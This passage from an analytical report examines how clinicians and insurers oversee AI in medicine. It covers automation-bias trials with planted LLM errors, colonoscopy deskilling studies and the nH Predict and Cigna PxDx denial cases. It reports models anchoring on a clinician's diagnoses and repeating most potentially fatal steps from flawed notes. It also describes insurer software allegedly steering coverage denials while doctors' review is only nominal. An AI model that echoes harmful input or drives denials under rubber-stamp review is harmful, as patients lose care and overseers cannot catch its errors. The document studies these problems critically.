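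The AI's labels can look accurate because they affect who gets treated. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. A physician who only counts recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, when the difference arose because fewer patients in the second group got the drug. In a real clinic, about five patients would fail to recover because of the label. To find the error, the physician has to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

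Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable interpretation. Medical training teaches physicians to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease, so deferring at the start was sensible. Their ratings at the end, after 60 outcomes, are harder to defend, particularly for the useless drug.

The experiments also don't show that AI labels are especially persuasive, because no group received the same labels from another source. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The results do show that seeing outcomes is not enough for doctors to notice that a system is failing. Someone has to compare the outcomes in the right way, which is difficult to do from memory while treating one patient at a time.

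### Whether reliance wears down skill

A reviewer who can't do the task without the software will struggle to correct it. If using AI erodes doctors' skills, review will get worse over time even if the system stays the same. In a survey of US health-care workers, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

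The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

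In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

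| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

If AI caused the fall, the fall also undermines a common way of testing these systems, which is to compare doctors' performance with and without AI. In the months after the software was introduced, doctors found more with it on than off, so a trial confined to those months would have favoured AI. But they found no more with it than they had before it was introduced. Such a comparison can favour AI simply because doctors have become worse at working without it.

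But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues point to one possible cause, Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after, so the endoscopists had a heavier diagnostic caseload and perhaps a different mix of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the adjustment probably did not remove every difference between the patients, and that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether they were rushing.

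Another, weaker objection comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which argues that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the study's other measures. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, close to the 21% relative drop in the detection rate. The fall in adenomas per examination narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a similar drop.

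Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but three of those with lower rates did few examinations in that last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination, the group's final rate was not clearly higher than its rate before AI.

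This isn't an exact replication. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean they never relied on it much.

Okumura and colleagues studied a centre that, as in Poland, continued to perform examinations both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations over three years. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers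 of the software.

The case that AI erodes endoscopists' skill is therefore weak so far. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that their endoscopists' skills were unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons in so short a time. If AI did cause the Polish decline, a lapse of attention seems more likely than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. Doctors who get used to software that points things out may search less actively on days when it is off, and recover the habit once the software is removed.

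None of these studies followed people who learned the task with AI from the beginning and may never acquire the skill themselves. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors answer first could help preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take more time per patient. That would be a reason to use cognitive forcing even if it does not improve individual decisions, but their experiment was too short to test whether it preserves skill.

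## Language models in diagnosis: doctors who receive wrong advice

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, answers in paragraphs, whereas the system in the heart-sound experiment gave doctors one word and no reasons. The doctor pastes in the patient's history, examination findings and test results, and the model returns a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. It can also give the findings for and against each condition and suggest what to do next. The doctor can ask questions or object.

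### Why a fluent argument is hard to check

A model's error can be easier to catch when the model gives its reasons. In a trial that Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) describe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the model wrote that a patient had a fever. A physician objected that the case description did not mention one, and the model immediately agreed, adding that the recorded temperature was only 99.6°F.

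Other errors are harder to look up. For example, an explanation can be entirely true but leave out the one finding that points to a different disease. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people detect flaws in a model's reasoning. Participants tended to trust the model despite flawed reasoning when they agreed with its answer, and a confident tone made them worse at spotting errors.

The explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that models can justify an answer after the fact, and reports that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful to the answer's real cause than explanations of incorrect ones. A doctor who finds the reasoning sound therefore can't conclude that the model will correctly diagnose the next, slightly different patient.

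All this plausibly makes automation bias worse than it is with a bare label, but Sánchez found no study that tested the idea directly.

### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether doctors with training in AI would still follow bad advice. They report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors were registered in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read advice from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

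Half the doctors received GPT-4o's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the doctor's top diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

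| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors in the three cases that contained them. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points overall and 37 points for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger still.

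The trial tested how doctors respond to errors that the researchers planted, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough to keep wrong advice from misleading doctors.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information misleads doctors, so the result may have little to do with AI. A mistaken referral letter might have lowered the scores just as much.

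The trial can't resolve this objection. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) from Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists only two groups, and both received advice from the model. Separating the two explanations would require a third group of doctors who read the same flawed text but believed a human colleague had written it. If those doctors did just as badly, the wrong information would be the cause. If they did better, the difference would measure how much extra weight doctors give to advice because it comes from AI.

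*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues used this kind of control. Humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered accuracy under either label. This result supports the objection, but the experiment didn't test whether a language model's fluency makes its mistakes more persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to present the same mistake both as a brief note and as a polished explanation.

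A fourth group with no advice would also help, because doctors would have got some of the cases wrong anyway. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), software that reads tissue samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120. The pathologist had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software, so counting every match as deference could greatly overstate the software's influence.

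The objection affects what a hospital should do, though wrong advice remains just as dangerous to patients. If doctors are no more likely to accept wrong advice from AI than from colleagues, warning them about AI in particular will achieve little. The hospital should instead check whether the model is wrong more often than the people and books its doctors would otherwise consult.

### A traffic light for advice

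The Lahore team next tried to warn doctors about unreliable advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received advice containing errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice.

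In the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the light depends on the mean of the confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 give the advice. It is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's average accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could range from very small to about as large as the loss in the first trial. The score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it can't show whether the cues also led doctors to reject some sound advice. The trial can't show which cues helped.

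The light may have worked by doing some of the doctors' checking for them. A red light means that other software rated the advice as doubtful, so it gives the doctor a second opinion as well as a reminder to think. That would still be useful, but it might work less well outside the trial. The models in the trial were rating errors that humans had inserted, and they may be worse at detecting the kinds of errors they make themselves, particularly as GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. If all three made the same mistake, the doctor could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

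### Whether explanations help

Showing doctors the reasons behind a recommendation is an older idea. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations, some of which were systematically biased. The biased ones lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Language models can explain their advice in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a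 single diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better mainly because they followed correct advice more often, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. They followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the table gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

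The researchers tried to adjust for that second advantage. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The radiologists may not have checked the reasoning very closely. When the diagnosis was correct, they followed it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time if it didn't.

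The list of five diagnoses is a more worrying format because radiologists usually accepted the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. However, the model gave wrong advice on different cases in each format, so the comparison between formats is not exact.

Citations give the doctor something more definite to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they committed to an answer first, as in cognitive forcing, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each passage supported it, after which they could change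 their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Physicians may have checked whether the passage matched CORA's answer instead of whether the answer was right.

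The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. But the result is a reason to doubt that showing sources is enough to protect doctors from a model's mistakes.

### Doctors who make the model's answers worse

Physicians in Chanda's study missed more correct answers by rejecting CORA's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician's final answer was still wrong in 61 of them. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of them.

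The study's counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors, a correction rate of 34%, but their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases CORA had got right, a wrongful override rate of 10%. The correction rate was therefore about three times the wrongful override rate. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the correction rate would have to be more than seven times the wrongful override rate for review to improve on the system.

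CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in this experiment. With GPT-5, it scored 93% on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew their sample. At that accuracy, the factor rises from seven to 13.

Other trials follow the same pattern. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did far better by itself. Everett and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that trial, used the same six cases and scoring system to test a different way of working with GPT-4. The medical reference service epocrates reports how the physicians in Goh's trial scored when they had access to the model.

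| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In every row, the doctors scored higher with the model than without it, though only slightly in Goh's trial, and the model alone scored highest. In Everett's trial, the difference between the model alone and the doctors using it could easily be due to chance.

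One proposed explanation for Goh's result was that the physicians were not skilled at prompting the model. Everett and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that made GPT-4 compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 physicians in their trial gained much more than Goh's had, although the model was no more accurate. The design probably explains some of the difference, but experience with generative AI may also have helped, since only 8% of these physicians had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

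When doctors answered first and then consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but still fell in 8%.

### Who should go first

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the model's analysis before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it before scored 3.0 points higher overall, but this difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the same group scored 8.9 points higher.

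The researchers planted no errors, and the model was usually right, so doctors who anchored on its answer would usually have benefited. Seeing the answer first could do more harm when the model is wrong, so this result may not contradict the advice that doctors should commit to a judgement first.

Letting the doctor go first also has an unexpected drawback, because the model's answer can be anchored to the doctor's. Doctors in that group pasted their own diagnoses into the chat along with the case. Although the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently, in a sample of 29 cases from each group, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them and 3% of the time when it didn't. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation may only be reading their own diagnoses repeated back.

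*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. In one condition, the input also included notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The share of the models' lists that included the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

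The notes also recommended some harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, the most severe category, while Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it.

The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often when the notes included it, although they may sometimes have copied it. It might therefore be sensible for the doctor to write down an answer but show it to the model only after the model has given its own. The two opinions would then be independent, so a disagreement would be informative, and the doctor could still supply anything the model had overlooked.

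### From written cases to patients

Written cases favour the model, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Everett and colleagues note that language models are also trained on texts that include many such cases.

Some newer studies use real patients. In one from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians diagnosed 76 emergency patients from their records. At the first assessment, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The study tested the model alone, not doctors using it.

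At the same hospital, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know whether they were judging AMIE's work or a doctor's rated the lists of diagnoses about equally, but rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

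AMIE did not outperform the doctors in this study, although models often do on written cases. The comparison wasn't equal, because the doctors met the patients and received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand. Their own lists therefore weren't independent of AMIE's.

### Whether models should decide alone

If doctors lower a model's accuracy, a hospital could get better diagnoses by using the model alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors, argues that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors using AI at work such as diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. It predicts that AI will be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

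Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. The essay also relies on the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that adding a human to an AI that outperforms them tends to make the results worse. It predicts that doctors will override good advice because they distrust algorithms, and will lose skills as they use AI more. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors.

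The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from simulated cases, as the authors acknowledge. In one comparison, the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The colonoscopy evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill is weak. Two authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

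Their most persuasive example is a much narrower task, adjusting insulin doses. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Blood sugar readings soon reveal a wrong dose, so the system can correct it and the clinic can see whether the system works, whereas a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for months. The trial is therefore a better argument for autonomy in closely measured tasks than for handing over diagnosis as a whole.

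The American Medical Association opposes letting language models treat patients without a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. His argument relies on what patients want now, which could change, and doesn't address whether a doctor's involvement improves care.

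*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman give a stronger reply. Rodman also worked on the Everett and AMIE studies. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from those in the trials behind the guidelines, so good care often departs from the technically correct answer. Someone has to be accountable for that departure, and software can't be, because it faces no consequences.

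The doctors' more practical plans in the AMIE study fit Parsons and Rodman's argument. A separate test of written treatment decisions in the Boston emergency study counts against it, because o1 scored 89% and physicians 34%. Parsons and Rodman could reply that such a test assumes there is a correct answer to score against, which they deny. Better evidence would come from comparing patients' outcomes when doctors follow a model's plan and when they depart from it.

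Their argument also leaves open who should make the diagnosis. A clinician could take responsibility for the treatment and leave the diagnosis to a model that has proved more accurate. However, Parsons and Rodman say responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. If the diagnosis is wrong, a clinician who accepted it without checking may reason carefully about treating a disease the patient doesn't have.

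## Health insurance: algorithms that predict care and the doctors who sign denials

A doctor who reviews claims for a health insurer works for the company that would have to pay and has usually never met the patient, whereas a doctor who asks a language model about a diagnosis is usually treating the patient.

US insurers often require approval before they pay for expensive care, a requirement called prior authorisation. They also review care while it is under way and bills after it is over. A denial often means the insurer considers the care medically unnecessary.

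Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits and receives a fixed payment per member. These insurers require approval before treatment (prior authorisation) far more often than traditional Medicare does. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2023, compared with fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare.

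Post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a fracture, follows a hospital stay. Patients often receive it in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers a stay there only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Patients recover, so insurers check repeatedly whether the need continues, and they sometimes stop paying before the patient's own doctors think the patient is ready to leave.

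### From prediction to denial

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, has its subsidiary naviHealth manage this care using a tool called nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million. It estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will have and what help they will need at home.

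The length of stay a tool forecasts can differ from the length a patient needs. Some of the earlier patients whose stays inform the forecast may have left because their insurer stopped paying. Even if the tool predicted the median stay of similar patients perfectly, half of them would stay longer. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, blurred the distinction between predicted and needed care when it told The Minnesota Star Tribune that staff use the tool to suggest "the care and services they should be receiving" (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

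UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a denial process in which a person can intervene at every step.

| Step | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a place in a facility | Care coordinator | Approve it or refer it to a medical director |
| Planning the stay | Care coordinator | Set the dates for reviews, with help from nH Predict |
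| Review during the stay | Care coordinator | Collect the facility's records, then approve more days or refer the case |
| Decision on a referred case | Medical director | Approve or deny coverage |
| Appeal | Independent reviewers, later a judge | Reverse the denial |

naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then.

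Even if this account is accurate, the prediction could affect denials through the timing of reviews. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of a wrong denial. A patient reviewed twice has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of at least one wrong denial, and a patient reviewed four times has an 18.5% chance. A short forecast that prompts earlier and more frequent reviews would lead to more wrong denials, even if the medical director never saw the forecast.

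Coordinators also choose which cases reach a medical director. If they felt pressure to match the forecast, they might refer more patients whose stays exceeded it. Denials would then rise even if medical directors judged each case as before.

The plaintiffs allege such pressure. Citing an investigation by the news site STAT, they say that naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

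For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Applying that target to each patient would leave coordinators almost no room for judgement. Applying it to the average stay would leave more, but coordinators would have to offset an extra week for one patient with shorter stays for others. Either way, agreeing with the software would help staff meet the target, even when the software was wrong.

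### The Lokken case so far

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of physicians.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims in the case proceed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The surviving claims concern the company's own promises. It told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can try to prove that it broke its contracts by leaving those decisions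 to software. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that nH Predict denied anyone care.

In the next important ruling, its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. They include material on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, documents from the company's internal AI review board, and records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The magistrate judge left for later the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

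Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that physicians determine medical necessity, "not AI".

In September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In its answer of 4 September, UnitedHealth notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members.

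In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review they were promised. Members could win on that argument without proving that any particular patient needed more care, so the case may never establish how many denials were wrong.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this on an allegation that appeals reverse over 90% of denials, which UnitedHealth also denies. Even if that figure is correct, it covers only the denials that someone appealed. The plaintiffs say that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that estimate comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

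According to figures Potter cites, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

Take 1,000 denials at those rates. Patients appeal 120 and win 96. Nobody re-examines the other 880. If *s* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then the share of all denials that were wrong is

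sr + (1 − s)u

provided that every successful appeal corrected a real error and every failed one confirmed a correct denial. The appeal figures give *s* and *r* but not *u*.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96 |
| 20% | 272 |
| 80% | 800 |
| 100% | 976 |

With a reversal rate of 80%, the share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. The plaintiffs' figures give a range of 0.18% to 99.98%, so the 90% reversal rate is almost useless for estimating how many denials were wrong overall.

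Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *r*. But some of the people with the most to lose are too ill or confused to appeal, or don't know that they can. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a House committee, used similar reversal rates to question another insurer, Cigna. In her letter, which ProPublica quotes, she added the caveat "if these figures are at all illustrative".

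Independent doctors could estimate *u* by re-examining a random sample of unappealed denials. A sample of 400 would normally give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true value. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar in a 2022 report, using a sample drawn from all prior authorisation denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019. The report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sampled week was just before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the result can't be used to judge the tool, but it is far below 80% or 90%.

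A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent records that the first reviewer didn't have. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court, which would make some reversals tactical.

The error rate for denials would also not be the error rate of nH Predict, which makes forecasts for patients whose care the company approves as well. Testing the forecasts would require knowing how long patients needed to stay. Using how long they actually stayed would be misleading, because a patient whose coverage ends on the predicted day will often leave then, making the forecast look accurate. The AI's labels in the experiments with an invented drug could look accurate for the same reason.

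### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a much simpler system. It checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for the test or procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list, the system approves payment automatically; otherwise, the claim goes into a batch for a company doctor to deny. Patients have usually had the test by then, so the risk to them is an unexpected bill.

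In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

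These figures are consistent. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, and 60,000 take 20 hours, which one person could easily fit into a month. The former doctor's estimate comes to 0.2 seconds per claim. The average is probably just the total time divided by the number of claims, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

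Cigna disputes the report's accuracy, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's. It argues that PxDx pays doctors and hospitals faster, leaves medical directors more time for complicated cases, and should not cost patients anything extra when they use in-network providers. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, acknowledged in an interview broadcast by OPB that the system approves some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about those it denies. Cigna (2025) also denies in court filings that PxDx is an "algorithm". The oversight question is the same whether or not that word applies, because software picks out the claims and a doctor is supposed to check them.

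A doctor who doesn't open the file can't tell a correct denial from a wrong one. For example, a patient's records might contain a second diagnosis that justifies the test but isn't on the claim. If the doctor signs every denial in the batch, the correction rate and the wrongful override rate are both zero, and the final decisions are as accurate as the list. This goes beyond automation bias, since the doctor doesn't form a judgement for the software to distort.

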